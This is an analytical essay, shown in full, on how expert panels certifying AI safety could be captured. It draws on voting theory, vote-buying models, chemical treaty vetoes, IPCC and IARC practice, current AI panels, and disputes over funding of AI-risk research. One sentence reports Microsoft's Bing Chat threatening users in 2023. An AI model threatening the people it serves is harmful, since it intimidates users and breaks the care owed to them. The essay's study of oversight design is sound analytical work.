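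The effect can be large on a panel of 15. The figures here assume the earlier error rates, equal numbers of safe and dangerous systems, and experts who each want clearance only if they are at least 90 percent sure that the system is safe. Under unanimity, experts who see signs of danger would vote to clear about 60 percent of the time. The panel would wrongly clear about 0.7 percent of dangerous systems and correctly clear about 28 percent of safe ones. Under the ten-vote rule, the same experts would have no reason to vote against their own evidence, and the panel would wrongly clear about 0.4 percent of dangerous systems and correctly clear about 94 percent of safe ones.

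It is less clear whether real people vote like this. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) had groups of three or six people decide by majority or unanimity. Under unanimity, many people voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their own information pointed to innocence. This roughly matched the theory, but the groups' decisions matched it less well. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds communication between jurors and the possibility of a mistrial to the model. Under general conditions, jurors then vote sincerely, and unanimity leads to fewer errors than any other rule.

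A safety panel would presumably discuss a case before voting, which supports the defence of unanimity. But the argument from mistrials applies only if a split vote leads to a new hearing. If a split vote means refusal, one dissenter can block certification. Discussion also doesn't help with a member who has something to hide, and under unanimity, someone who wants to block certification needs only one such member.

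### Buying a vote for nothing

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2000) showed that bribing a panel of 15 may cost less than bribing a single official, and may even cost nothing. In its example, three neighbours own a green space and vote by majority on whether to sell it to a developer. All three oppose the sale. The developer promises each neighbour slightly more than he would lose from the sale, but only if his yes vote is decisive, meaning that exactly one of the other two also votes yes.

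Each neighbour's vote changes the outcome only if the other two split, and in that case voting yes earns him more than he loses. Voting yes is therefore never worse and sometimes better, so all three vote yes. No single vote is then decisive, so the developer keeps the money. The same scheme works for a panel of any size under any rule except unanimity, where every vote for the proposal is decisive and the developer would have to pay everyone.

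The scheme works only if members believe the promise and care only about the result and the money, and if the developer can see how each member voted. In the version he published in 2007, Dal Bó names being able to reward decisive votes differently as a key condition. If the developer can only offer a fixed sum for each yes vote, it has to fully compensate a majority of the members. It also has to pay more to members who dislike being seen to vote yes.

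Few companies would put such an offer in writing, but a similar logic applies to careers. An expert who expects clearance to pass anyway may see no point in annoying a possible future employer by voting against it. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* describes a real case like this. Testimony suggests that the American union leader Jimmy Hoffa, who went to prison for bribing jurors, tried to convince jurors that he had already bought the others. A juror who believed him would think his own vote mattered less and might accept a smaller bribe.

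A second bidder changes the price of capturing a panel. As Dal Bó notes, Groseclose and Snyder had already studied two parties who bribe legislators in turn, and used this to explain why winning coalitions are often larger than they need to be. Suppose a promoter under the ten-vote rule buys exactly ten members. A blocker who moves next has to win back only one, but would have to win back four if the promoter had bought 13. A large majority for clearance could therefore reflect either strong evidence or a promoter who expected opposition.

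### Persuading a few members first

The sponsor of a proposal can also persuade enough members of a group to approve it without paying anyone. *Consensus Building* (Caillaud and Tirole, 2007) found that the sponsor should give information selectively to key members and set off "persuasion cascades", in which those it has won over sway the rest. The sponsor does better when the members' interests are more alike, because members can then infer more from a colleague's approval about what they would have concluded themselves.

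A developer could do this by giving one respected panel member a long private briefing and access to the model. If nine colleagues follow her, her judgement alone decides ten votes. With the earlier error rates, the chance of false clearance rises from 0.4 to 30 percent, which is her own chance of being wrong. A blocker could do the same by showing one trusted member a frightening demonstration. The panel can make such cascades harder to start by banning private briefings, giving everyone the same access, and having each member write down a provisional verdict before discussion.

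### When agreement is a warning

The Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, had a rule that a defendant went free if every judge voted to convict. Dewan, in *When Consensus Acquits*, interprets this as a defence against capture. In his model, a captured court always convicts unanimously, whereas free judges usually disagree a little. A single dissent is therefore evidence that the court was free, and a vote to convict that falls one short of unanimity can be stronger evidence of guilt than a unanimous one.

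Even a small chance of capture can make a unanimous vote weaker evidence of safety than a split one. If the panel of 15 has the earlier error rates and there is a 1 percent chance that a promoter controls all of it, a unanimous vote to clear is only about 4.5 times as likely for a safe system as for a dangerous one. A vote of 10 to 5, which a fully captured panel would not produce, is about 35 times as likely for a safe system. These figures assume that members err independently, and real experts often agree because the evidence is clear. A unanimous clearance on a hard question is a reason to check who chose the members, but it would be foolish to refuse every system that gets 15 votes.

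A promoter who knew about such a check could tell one ally to dissent. Dewan argues that the Sanhedrin made this difficult by recording each judge's reasons, since a fake dissenter had to produce an argument that survived scrutiny. He also says the rule does not suit a court where a packed majority is enough. He lists other remedies for packing, including random assignment of panels, recusal, fixed terms and published reasons.

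Dewan and Dal Bó disagree about whether a larger panel is harder to buy. Dewan's captor pays for each judge, so a larger panel costs more, which he uses to explain why the Sanhedrin tried more serious cases before more judges. Dal Bó's briber pays nobody, so extra members add nothing to the cost. Dewan's assumption seems closer to hiring consultants or funding laboratories, which requires payment before the vote. Dal Bó's fits threats and promises that members expect to matter only if the vote is close.

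### Secret ballots

A secret ballot defeats Dal Bó's free scheme, because the briber can't tell whose vote was decisive. The briber can still promise members money if the proposal passes, but then it has to pay them. Secrecy also protects members from retaliation, which may be the greater danger when most employers in a field have an interest in the verdict.

But a secret ballot also removes the shame of casting a bad vote, and Dal Bó's formulas show when that matters more. Suppose each member of a three-person panel loses 10 units from a bad decision and 1 more from being seen to vote for it. A briber must then spend at least 3 units under open voting and slightly more than 20 under a secret ballot, so secrecy protects the panel better. If members instead lose 1 unit from the decision and 10 from being seen to vote for it, the briber must spend 22 under open voting but only about 2 under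 a secret ballot. Experts on a safety panel might be in either position, since they would all suffer from a catastrophe, but on a routine clearance the damage to their reputations may be all that restrains them.

Open votes also let outsiders compare members' votes with their financial ties, as researchers did with the US drug panels. Publishing secret votes years later would allow the same research, but a briber could wait until publication to check the vote and pay. For most safety panels, open votes with written reasons seem better, with secrecy reserved for when members have credible grounds to fear retaliation. Secrecy would achieve little under a unanimity rule, because a clearance would show that every member voted for it.

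### Random draws

Drawing each panel by lot from a larger roster stops an interested party from concentrating its allies on an important case. Suppose 12 of the 60 people on a roster are allies of one party. If that party could seat all 12 on a panel of 15, it could secure either verdict under a ten-vote rule. A random draw gives it three seats on average, and the chance that a promoter gets the ten seats it needs is about two in a million.

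Random draws protect less well against blockers because blockers need fewer seats. With the same 12 allies, a blocker has about a 3.5 percent chance of getting the six seats it needs under the ten-vote rule, and a 34 percent chance of getting the four it needs when clearance requires 12 votes. Under unanimity, it has a 98 percent chance of getting the one seat it needs. Random draws therefore work best with moderate thresholds.

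Draws from a larger roster still leave a promoter some influence, because three allies on an average panel are enough to make false clearance or false refusal considerably more likely, as the earlier table shows. A promoter can also try to fill the roster itself. If it fills 40 of the 60 places, an average panel will contain ten of its allies. Nor do draws protect against misleading evidence, since every panel would read the same file.

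Resubmission raises the risk further. If each new panel contains three captured promoters and has a 3.9 percent chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous system, a developer that applies ten times has about one chance in three of succeeding at least once. An unchanged system should therefore go to a new panel only when there is new evidence, and that panel should receive the record of every earlier refusal. The new members may then defer to the earlier verdicts, which makes their errors less independent, but that is probably better than letting a developer keep applying until it draws a favourable panel.

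## How voting rules have worked in treaty bodies and scientific panels

Most expert panels publish too little about their votes for anyone to check such calculations against them. Treaty bodies are an exception, because governments object in public and reporters attend the meetings. The Rotterdam Convention, a treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals, has 167 member states (called parties) and has used a veto rule since 2004. For about 20 years the rule has stopped the parties from following their own experts' advice on asbestos.

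### Asbestos and the veto

When the parties list a substance in the treaty's Annex III, exporting countries must share safety information and respect each importing country's decision on whether to accept it, but the treaty itself does not ban chemicals. A substance usually becomes a candidate after countries in two different regions have banned or severely restricted it. The Chemical Review Committee, a group of government-nominated experts, then checks those decisions against the treaty's criteria and makes a recommendation. The conference of all the parties makes the final decision by consensus.

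Chrysotile, or white asbestos, is still used in roofing and pipes. The World Health Organization states that its fibres cause cancers of the lung, larynx and ovary, according to Chemistry World's *Chrysotile will not be added to Rotterdam Convention's list of hazardous substances*. The convention's committee recommended listing chrysotile in February 2005, and the parties agreed in 2006 that it met the criteria for listing. The convention's *Chrysotile asbestos* records that nine conferences between 2006 and 2023 considered the recommendation without reaching consensus. A tenth also failed to reach consensus in May 2025.

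The countries using the veto have changed. In 2011 they included Canada, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Vietnam, according to Insurance Journal (2011). By 2023 Canada and Ukraine were speaking in favour of listing, according to *UN Convention Defiled*, by the anti-asbestos campaigner Kazan-Allen. The objectors that year were Russia, Kazakhstan, Zimbabwe, India, Kyrgyzstan and Pakistan. Belarus had joined the treaty by the 2025 conference and objected there. If other countries are ready to object, persuading one country to stop achieves little under a veto rule, even when that country is a former major exporter like Canada.

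The objectors in 2025 cited a lack of scientific evidence of harm and chrysotile's economic importance. The Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the Triple Conference of the Parties* (2025) states that these arguments fall outside the treaty's criteria. The EU is a party to the dispute, but economic importance is plainly separate from whether a substance is hazardous. The International Alliance of Trade Union Organisations "Chrysotile", an alliance of unions in the industry, has also been open about its interest. Its *Rotterdam Convention Meeting Concludes in Favour of Chrysotile Asbestos* (2019) thanked ten countries for keeping the mineral off the list and called it the safest commercial fibre.

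### The attempt to change the rule

In May 2023 Switzerland and 13 other countries proposed a way around the veto. If the parties could not agree to list a substance in Annex III, they could list it in a new Annex VIII by a three-quarters vote. According to a brochure from the Rotterdam Convention (2023), the new annex would have applied only to countries that ratified it, and only after three quarters of the parties had done so. A country that exported asbestos could therefore have avoided the new annex by not ratifying it.

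The proposal was possible because the treaty has two amendment rules. Changing Annex III requires consensus, but the parties can amend the treaty itself by a three-quarters vote once they have exhausted all efforts to agree. They had already voted in 2019 to create a new annex, which set up a compliance mechanism after 15 years of negotiation, according to SPREP's *The Chemicals Treaties (BRS Treaties)*. China argued in 2023 that the proposal amounted to changing Annex III and so needed consensus.

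The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service that covers UN environmental meetings, has the best record of what followed in its *2023 Conferences of the Parties to the Basel, Rotterdam, and Stockholm Conventions* (2023). Russia twice appealed against the president's decision to hold a vote, and each appeal required a secret ballot. The president won both, with 90 and then 95 of 141 votes. In the final ballot, also secret, 92 of 132 parties supported the amendment. The amendment needed 99 votes, so it failed by seven after about six hours of voting.

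OHS Reps' *GLOBAL*, a page for Australian workplace safety representatives, reports that 32 votes were cast against the proposal and that it fell seven votes short. These figures can't both be right, because 92 of 124 votes would have been only one short. India's delegate put the opposition at 40, which matches the Bulletin's total.

Kazan-Allen writes that delaying tactics pushed the final ballot so late that many delegates had left. The number of votes fell by nine after the second appeal, though some of those nine delegates may have abstained rather than left. Even if all nine had voted in favour, the amendment would have had 101 of 141 votes, five short of the 106 it needed, so delay alone probably did not decide the result.

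Some of the opposition also came from countries without an interest in asbestos. Japan, Argentina, Bolivia and Iran spoke in favour of listing chrysotile, but three days later they were among 30 countries that the Bulletin lists as wanting to postpone the amendment. Some governments may value consensus for its own sake, or want to keep a veto for a substance they care about more. India also pointed out that the 40 opposing countries had more than half the world's people. Because the ballot was secret, nobody can check which countries they were.

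### What has happened since

At the next conference, in 2025, the parties listed two pesticides, carbosulfan and a concentrated form of fenthion, and failed to agree on eight other candidates. The table tracks the seven candidates from 2023 and gives the Bulletin's counts of parties that openly objected that year, when the treaty had 165 parties.

| Candidate | Open objectors in 2023 | Result in 2023 | Result in 2025 |
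|---|---|---|---|
| Terbufos | None reported | Listed | Already listed |
| Carbosulfan | 2 | Blocked | Listed |
| Fenthion | 2 | Blocked | Listed |
| Acetochlor | 5 | Blocked | Blocked |
| Chrysotile asbestos | 6 | Blocked | Blocked |
| Iprodione | 6 | Blocked | Blocked |
| Paraquat formulations | 7 | Blocked | Blocked |

The two substances with the fewest objectors were listed, but only after about ten years. The counts may understate the opposition, since a government that opposes a listing can let another government take the blame for blocking it.

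Sources disagree about who is causing the remaining deadlock. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2025 Conferences of the Parties to the Basel, Rotterdam, and Stockholm Conventions* (2025) attributes it almost entirely to countries that produce the chemicals. The EU's note instead describes countries whose farmers use the pesticides and fear higher prices or shortages. In the draft minutes of the Rotterdam Convention (2025), several representatives said there was no affordable substitute for paraquat, a weedkiller. A speaker for a group of countries, discussing another pesticide, replied that a study had found no conclusive evidence that listing affects prices or trade. Even if the farmers are wrong about the effects of listing, they may sincerely fear them.

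Some countries also proposed procedural changes that would have helped blockers. Kazakhstan proposed letting the conference remove an item from its agenda if three meetings had failed to settle it, but withdrew the idea, which could have made a temporary veto permanent. Brazil wanted a new body whose tasks would include supervising the expert committee, which it accused of relying on poor national decisions. Most parties rejected this.

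Russia and Belarus had more success when they blocked the Central and Eastern European group's nominations to the expert and governing bodies of three chemicals treaties. When the matter reached the full conference, too few parties were present for a vote, and 16 seats stayed vacant. Romania later reported that the group had voted overwhelmingly for a list of candidates, but Russia disputed the group's right to vote. A veto over nominations can weaken an expert committee before it begins its assessments.

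The parties have not held a conference since then, and the next is due in April 2027. The expert committee met in September 2025 to review 35 national decisions on 18 pesticides. IISD's *CRC-21 Advances Work on Pesticides Amid Evolving HHPs Governance Landscape* reports that the committee found many of the decisions did not meet the criteria, often because a country had not evaluated the risk under its own conditions of use. This partly supports Brazil's complaint about the quality of national decisions, but it also shows that the committee rejects weak cases.

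### Whether voting explains Stockholm's record

The Stockholm Convention, which restricts or eliminates long-lasting toxic chemicals, has many of the same parties as the Rotterdam Convention and meets at the same time. Its parties can vote on a listing if they fail to agree. At their 2023 and 2025 conferences, they listed all six substances or groups of substances that their expert committee had recommended. The Rotterdam parties listed three of 11 candidates over the same two conferences.

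The parties to the Stockholm Convention first voted on a listing in 2015, when India repeatedly blocked action on the pesticide pentachlorophenol. EnviroNews Nigeria's *Toxic pesticide pentachlorophenol banned globally* reports the result as 94 to 2 with eight abstentions, while the same outlet's *Triple Cops* reports 90 to 2. On either count, a rule requiring consensus would have let India stop a listing that nearly every voting country wanted. Even when nobody calls a vote, the possibility of one may give a country that expects to lose a reason to bargain.

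Such a country can bargain for an exemption. In 2025 the parties agreed to eliminate the pesticide chlorpyrifos but allowed its continued use against locusts, cattle ticks, termites and other pests. One delegate complained that requests for exemptions had bypassed the expert committee's review. The parties also reopened their 2023 decision on UV-328, a plastic additive. The airline industry had told the experts that it was already replacing the additive in certain tapes and adhesives, but the additive was later found in nearly 4,000 aircraft. The listing rate therefore overstates how closely the parties follow their experts, because an interested party that can't prevent a decision under a voting rule can still weaken it.

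Other differences between the treaties could explain part of the gap. A Stockholm party can declare within a year that it does not accept a new listing, according to the International Environmental Agreements Database, so losing a vote has less serious consequences for it. Stockholm also has a fund to help poorer countries comply. Its first 12 chemicals were already mostly out of use, whereas many Rotterdam candidates still have sellers and users.

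Chlorpyrifos is a closer comparison, because both treaties considered it in the same fortnight. On 4 May 2025 the Stockholm parties agreed to eliminate it, with exemptions. On 8 May the Rotterdam parties failed to agree even to share information about trade in it. The chemical itself and new evidence can't explain the difference, but the exemptions could, as could the argument that a second treaty would duplicate the first.

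The voting rule probably explains much of the difference, since a handful of objectors could block a Rotterdam listing but not a Stockholm one. But we can't know what would have happened over the past 20 years if Rotterdam had used a three-quarters rule. Some countries might never have joined, and others might have put their effort into influencing who sat on the expert committee. Because products stay on sale by default under Rotterdam, its veto has helped those promoting a product rather than those trying to block it.

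### Governments editing climate scientists

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments a veto over the wording of its summaries for policymakers. Scientists write the long reports, and governments then approve each short summary line by line, by consensus, with the scientists in the room. The scientists can refuse a change that contradicts the full report, so governments can delete a finding more easily than they can insert a false one.

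Government approval has sometimes weakened the text. In Madrid in 1995, after objections from Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, delegates changed the description of human influence on the climate from "appreciable" to "discernible". In Berlin in 2014, governments removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income. Robert Stavins, an economist who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained in an open letter that governments had cut almost three quarters of the summary's text on cooperation. He thought they had removed any text that made even one government uncomfortable.

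These cases are not typical of the whole process. In a 2016 study, Katharine Mach and colleagues compared drafts with approved summaries and found that review and approval usually lengthened the summaries, by 17 to 53 percent in recent reports. The exceptions were politically sensitive passages on which governments could not agree. Length is a poor measure of strength because added words can dilute a message. Still, the study is evidence against the idea that governments mainly delete text.

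Defenders reply that a government can't easily dismiss a summary it has approved word by word. This is an advantage, but a limited one. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at the UN climate talks in Poland, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report, though they were willing to "note" it.

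The full chapters remain available after the approval session, so readers can check what the summary left out. If governments approve a summary of an AI safety verdict in this way, the experts should publish their own text first, so that any government that wants a warning removed has to seek its removal in public.

### How the cancer agency reaches a classification

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, keeps governments out of its evaluations. Its staff choose a working group of scientists for each meeting and publish the members' names and declared interests beforehand. An expert with useful knowledge and a conflict of interest can attend as an "invited specialist", who may answer questions but may not write about the cancer data or take part in the evaluation. Companies and campaign groups can send observers.

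The working group aims for consensus, which the agency defines as broad agreement, not unanimity. If agreement is not obvious, the chair can poll the members, and the report can describe a minority's view and reasons. This lets a lone dissenter put an objection on record without stopping the decision. In 2011, for example, a large majority classified the kind of radio waves mobile phones emit as possibly carcinogenic, and the published summary noted that a few members considered the human evidence inadequate.

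In March 2015, a panel of 17 experts from 11 countries classified the weedkiller glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". They judged the evidence that it causes cancer to be limited in humans and sufficient in animals, and found strong evidence that it can damage DNA. In November the European Food Safety Authority concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer, and all but one of the experts from member states agreed.

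The two bodies had asked different questions and used different evidence. The cancer agency assesses whether a substance can cause cancer at some level of exposure, while regulators mainly want to know whether it does so in realistic use. The agency accepts only public studies, but the European assessment also included unpublished ones from manufacturers. Two honest panels could therefore have disagreed, but each side accused the other of bias.

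The agency's critics focused on two people. Christopher Portier, a statistician who worked part-time for an environmental campaign group, attended as an invited specialist. He had earlier chaired the group that recommended glyphosate for review, and soon after the classification he began paid work for lawyers suing Monsanto, which made glyphosate. Under the conflict rule he could not take part in the evaluation, but he could still influence the agenda and the discussion.

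The other was the working group's chair, Aaron Blair, who knew of unpublished data from a large study of American farm workers that showed no clear link with cancer. Reuters reported in 2017 that he had testified that the data would have weakened the evidence for a link in humans. The agency answered that its rules excluded unpublished work. This exclusion prevents companies from submitting studies that outsiders can't check, but here it also kept out reassuring evidence from independent researchers. The researchers' analysis, published later that year, found no overall association with the cancer that had most concerned the working group.

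The regulators' critics also had evidence. Monsanto had ghostwritten the review that regulators had relied on for years, and had planned a public campaign against the agency's decision before the meeting. In 2019 Stefan Weber and Helmut Burtscher reported that a German agency had copied about half of its assessment of the published health studies for the European review from the manufacturers' application. The German agency replied that it had checked the passages and that adopting them was normal practice.

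None of this shows that anyone rigged the vote in Lyon. Monsanto's observer at the meeting told the company that the meeting had followed the agency's rules, according to an email that *Le Monde* later quoted. The more worrying weaknesses came earlier, when officials chose the topic, the members and the kinds of study that would count.

### The AI panels that exist

Three international bodies now bring experts together to assess advanced AI. None of them issues safety verdicts, and they are too new to have a record of being gamed, so the following points concern only their rules.

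The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, and in 2025 the European Commission invited applications for up to 60 places. The panel can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. The alert must give reasons. The Act sets no voting threshold and leaves the procedure to a separate Commission regulation.

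If a full panel of 60 decided by simple majority, 30 members could block an alert. A developer would probably find it easier to influence the response to an alert, because the Commission may investigate but does not have to. The Commission also selects the panel's experts.

Members must be independent of all AI providers and must publish their interests. The Act has no equivalent ban on ties to organisations that campaign about AI risk, although members must be impartial and may not take instructions from anyone. An ally of a blocker could therefore pass the eligibility test more easily than an ally of a promoter. But a false alert would do limited damage, because an alert starts an inquiry and does not take a model off the market.

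The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The Secretary-General proposes 40 members after an open call for nominations, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel writes an annual report that may inform policy but not prescribe it.

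The Assembly appointed the first members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the US delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's authority. Under the consensus rule that Russia and Belarus exploited at the chemicals conferences, those two objections could have left all 40 seats empty. Voting prevented that, but a majority of states could also keep rejecting lists until they got the people they wanted. The nationality limit makes the panel harder for any one country to dominate, but it also keeps out many qualified people, because so many AI researchers work in the United States and China.

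The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has no vote that anyone could capture. Independent experts write it, and an advisory panel nominated by about 30 countries and several international organisations comments on drafts. The chair has ultimate responsibility for the content. The report mostly records disagreement in the text, without attributing positions to named people. The first full report, published in January 2025, says that some experts consider a loss of human control over AI implausible, others likely, and others unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention.

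This arrangement protects minority views, and no government can delete a sentence by refusing consensus. But a reader can't tell whether a view attributed to "some experts" is held by three people or half the field. A promoter could exploit this by quoting only the experts who doubt the risks, and a blocker by quoting only those who are alarmed. The arrangement also depends heavily on one chair, whom any government can ignore. *Time* reported that the United States declined to back the second report, published in February 2026.

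| Body | Who controls the roster | How members express a judgement | Most exposed point |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | European Commission | Reasoned alert about a model | The Commission need not act on an alert |
| UN scientific panel | Secretary-General proposes, General Assembly appoints | Annual report without policy prescriptions | States can bargain over the list of members |
| International AI Safety Report | Chair leads the writers; governments nominate advisers | Review that describes disagreements | Readers can't see how many experts hold each view |

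A government that turned one of these bodies into a certifier would have to add a voting threshold, a default outcome and a rule for vacant seats. It would be worth keeping the UN panel's limits on nationality and employer, and the EU panel's public declarations of interests, expanded to cover money from campaign groups. The AI Safety Report's practice of describing disagreement would be more useful if each member also signed a position, so that readers could check whether "broad agreement" meant 14 of 15 members or only eight.

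## Influence on the evidence about AI risk, from developers and from their critics

Few AI safety verdicts exist to check for interference, so researchers and journalists have examined what a future panel would rely on, including research, company data, expert opinion and public debate. They have documented a lot of money and some concealment, but have rarely tested whether either changed anyone's conclusions about AI risk.

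### What researchers have counted as developer influence

The broadest count comes from *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026). Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The researchers listed 27 mechanisms that could lead to it, from lobbying and bribery to sponsoring events and "playing victim", and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Apart from attempts to influence public debate, the most common involved companies disregarding existing laws or interpreting them in contentious ways.

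The result depends heavily on the choice of articles. Of the 100 articles, 25 came from a collection that experts had compiled on regulation and capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three AI summits and the EU AI Act negotiations. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the first group and 3 percent of the second. The 249 instances are therefore a record of what journalists reported, which may differ a lot from what companies did.

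Two people coded each article. Before comparing notes, they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion, which corrects oversights but doesn't show that another team would reach the same answers. Some of the categories also cover opposite behaviour, such as a company playing down a danger ("undermining risks") and exaggerating its system's powers ("hyping"). Birhane and colleagues say their results can't show any effect on regulation.

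Interviews can uncover influence that reporters miss. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 policy experts in government, universities and nonprofits. Fifteen named agenda-setting, or influence over which questions officials consider, and ten named influence over academics. The interviewer showed them a list of channels of influence before asking which ones mattered, which may have prompted some answers.

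Wei and colleagues count industry influence as capture only if it leads to a policy that harms the public interest. This definition is sensible but hard to apply, because the experts named 14 different goals that AI regulation should serve. Most of them did not think that companies had captured US AI policy by early 2024. They were more worried that capture would produce weak rules, or none, than strict rules to keep out competitors.

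Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, examined the financial ties of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, including 49 who had published on AI ethics since 2015. Of these, 19 had received a grant or award from a large technology company, 14 had not, and the records of the other 16 were too incomplete to tell. The reported share of 58 percent leaves out those 16, so the true share could be anywhere from 39 to 71 percent.

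A wider measure, which also counts past jobs and funding during graduate study, found ties for 32 of 33 professors, or 97 percent. But one known tie was enough to count someone as connected, while counting someone as unconnected presumably required information about every kind of tie. Professors without ties were therefore more likely to be classed as unknown and left out of the 33. With the unknowns included, 32 of 49 professors, or 65 percent, had a known tie, which is still high. Abdalla and Abdalla did not compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded professors, and they say they can't prove that any company intended to influence academia.

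Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue from individual cases that control of data may matter more than grants. Four Meta employees gave the US Congress documents to support their allegation that the company had hidden research on children's safety in virtual reality. They said that Meta had deleted evidence of harm and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data about children. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. If the employees are right about the lawyers, a rule requiring companies to hand over unpublished results would not have been enough, because some of the data would never have been collected.

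In another of their cases, researchers at Twitter studied whether fact-checking notes written by users reduced the sharing of false posts, but counted only the sharing that took place after a note appeared. Most of the sharing had already happened by then, so the notes looked more effective than they were. This case is the closest any of the four studies comes to showing an effect on findings, and it concerns social media. None of the four compares industry-funded tests of whether an AI model is dangerous with independent ones.

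### Whether to wait for evidence

Someone who controls the evidence can also benefit from a rule that nobody may act without it. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) make this argument about AI regulation in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. Their premise is that the available evidence is a biased sample of the risks, partly because developers choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, and a new kind of disaster leaves no evidence in advance, as when the space shuttle Challenger exploded on its tenth flight after nine successful ones.

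A regulator who acts only on existing evidence will therefore tend to neglect risks that are hidden, hard to measure or new. To correct for this, Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules, which govern how they do it. Process rules include registering large models, reporting incidents and paying for outside risk assessments. Uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because they produce the missing evidence.

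They also suggest that some calls for evidence are a delaying tactic. They print a doctor's 1965 testimony on tobacco beside a 2024 letter on AI from members of Congress and invite readers to guess which is which. But honest and dishonest people can ask for more evidence in the same words. Their complaint about disclosure is stronger. Seventeen researchers wrote an article called "A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy", and five had company ties that the article did not list. One was Meta's vice president of AI research. The researchers later added a note saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations and that the views were their own, but the note did not name the companies.

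The best reply is that the seventeen researchers never asked governments to do nothing. They wanted a high standard of evidence for "highly committal policy", but the same article called for a registry, evaluations and incident reporting. Casper and colleagues acknowledge these proposals in a footnote. In a 2025 article in *Science*, many of the same researchers wrote that policy should help generate evidence as well as follow it. The two groups therefore nearly agree on process rules.

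They still disagree about costly restrictions. If missing evidence and alarming evidence both count in favour of a restriction, it is hard to see what could count against one. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argue that estimates of the risk from human-level AI have little meaning because there are no past cases to check them against. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants regulators to first establish how much danger AI adds to that of existing computer systems. Casado has an obvious financial interest, but regulators should still want to know the answer.

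As with tobacco, demands for more evidence can help either promoters or blockers, depending on the default. Process rules would be useful under either default, since the same test records could expose a dangerous model or show that an alarm was exaggerated.

### Whether donors paid for the alarm

Critics of AI regulation accuse a few rich donors of buying the appearance of a consensus on catastrophic risk. They usually name Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, whose main funder is the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. He was also an early investor in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's grants are public. It gave $55 million to start Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in 2019. It has also funded the Center for AI Safety, which organised a well-known statement on extinction risk, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology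 fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Politico described the Horizon programme in 2023 as part of a billionaire-backed network.

The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) draws on government records about Jason Matheny, the Georgetown centre's founding director. He held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022 and used a little-known law to hire staff. According to the article, he and the people he hired had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic, and the staff later pushed for policies that Anthropic supported.

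Records can document the hiring, but whether it served Anthropic has to be inferred. The dates make it doubtful that it did, because Anthropic was founded in 2021 and released its first commercial model in 2023. The White House also had other reasons to want Matheny, who had run the US intelligence agencies' research organisation before he went to Georgetown. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, makes a related charge against organisations that publish warnings about AI. Backing from a company's allies is a looser tie than payment from the company, but readers of the warnings might reasonably want to know about either.

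Horizon says its funders play no part in choosing or placing its fellows. A more general reply is that some of the most prominent people who warn about AI did not need the money. Geoffrey Hinton left a well-paid job at Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about the risks, and Yoshua Bengio was among the world's most cited computer scientists before he took up the subject.

This is a good answer to the charge that donors bought people's opinions, but it doesn't rule out industrial selection. If donors mostly fund researchers who are already worried, the field could look more alarmed than it would under neutral funding, even if every researcher is sincere. Modest sums might be enough to have this effect in a small field like research on extinction risk. Testing for it would take the same kind of comparison as testing for the influence of industry money.

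### Whether developers promote the fear of extinction

Kayser-Bril (2026) makes a different accusation, that the developers themselves spread the alarm. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, he contrasts AI executives with the cigarette makers of 1953, who asked for more research into present harms. He argues that AI executives talk about future catastrophes to draw politicians' attention away from discrimination and deepfakes and to convince them that only the developers can control the technology.

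Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. In March 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, Elon Musk and others called for a pause in training the most powerful models, but none of the executives who signed actually paused. That September, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated a warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, then praised voluntary rules that companies had drawn up in the United States. Kayser-Bril cites no internal documents, and he thinks executives more likely noticed how well the story worked than agreed on it in secret.

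The executives who called for a pause but kept developing AI do look insincere, although a person can want everyone to stop and still refuse to stop alone. Other parts of the timeline fit the argument less well. Sam Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence in a blog post in early 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI and years before anyone drafted the AI Act. Kayser-Bril writes that earlier government documents, such as one from 2016, never listed societal collapse among the risks of AI. But the White House's main report on AI that year described a scenario in which machines might leave humans extinct, though it advised that such concerns should have little effect on current policy. The final AI Act also added duties for makers of the most capable general-purpose models, which would be an unexpected result of a campaign to weaken it.

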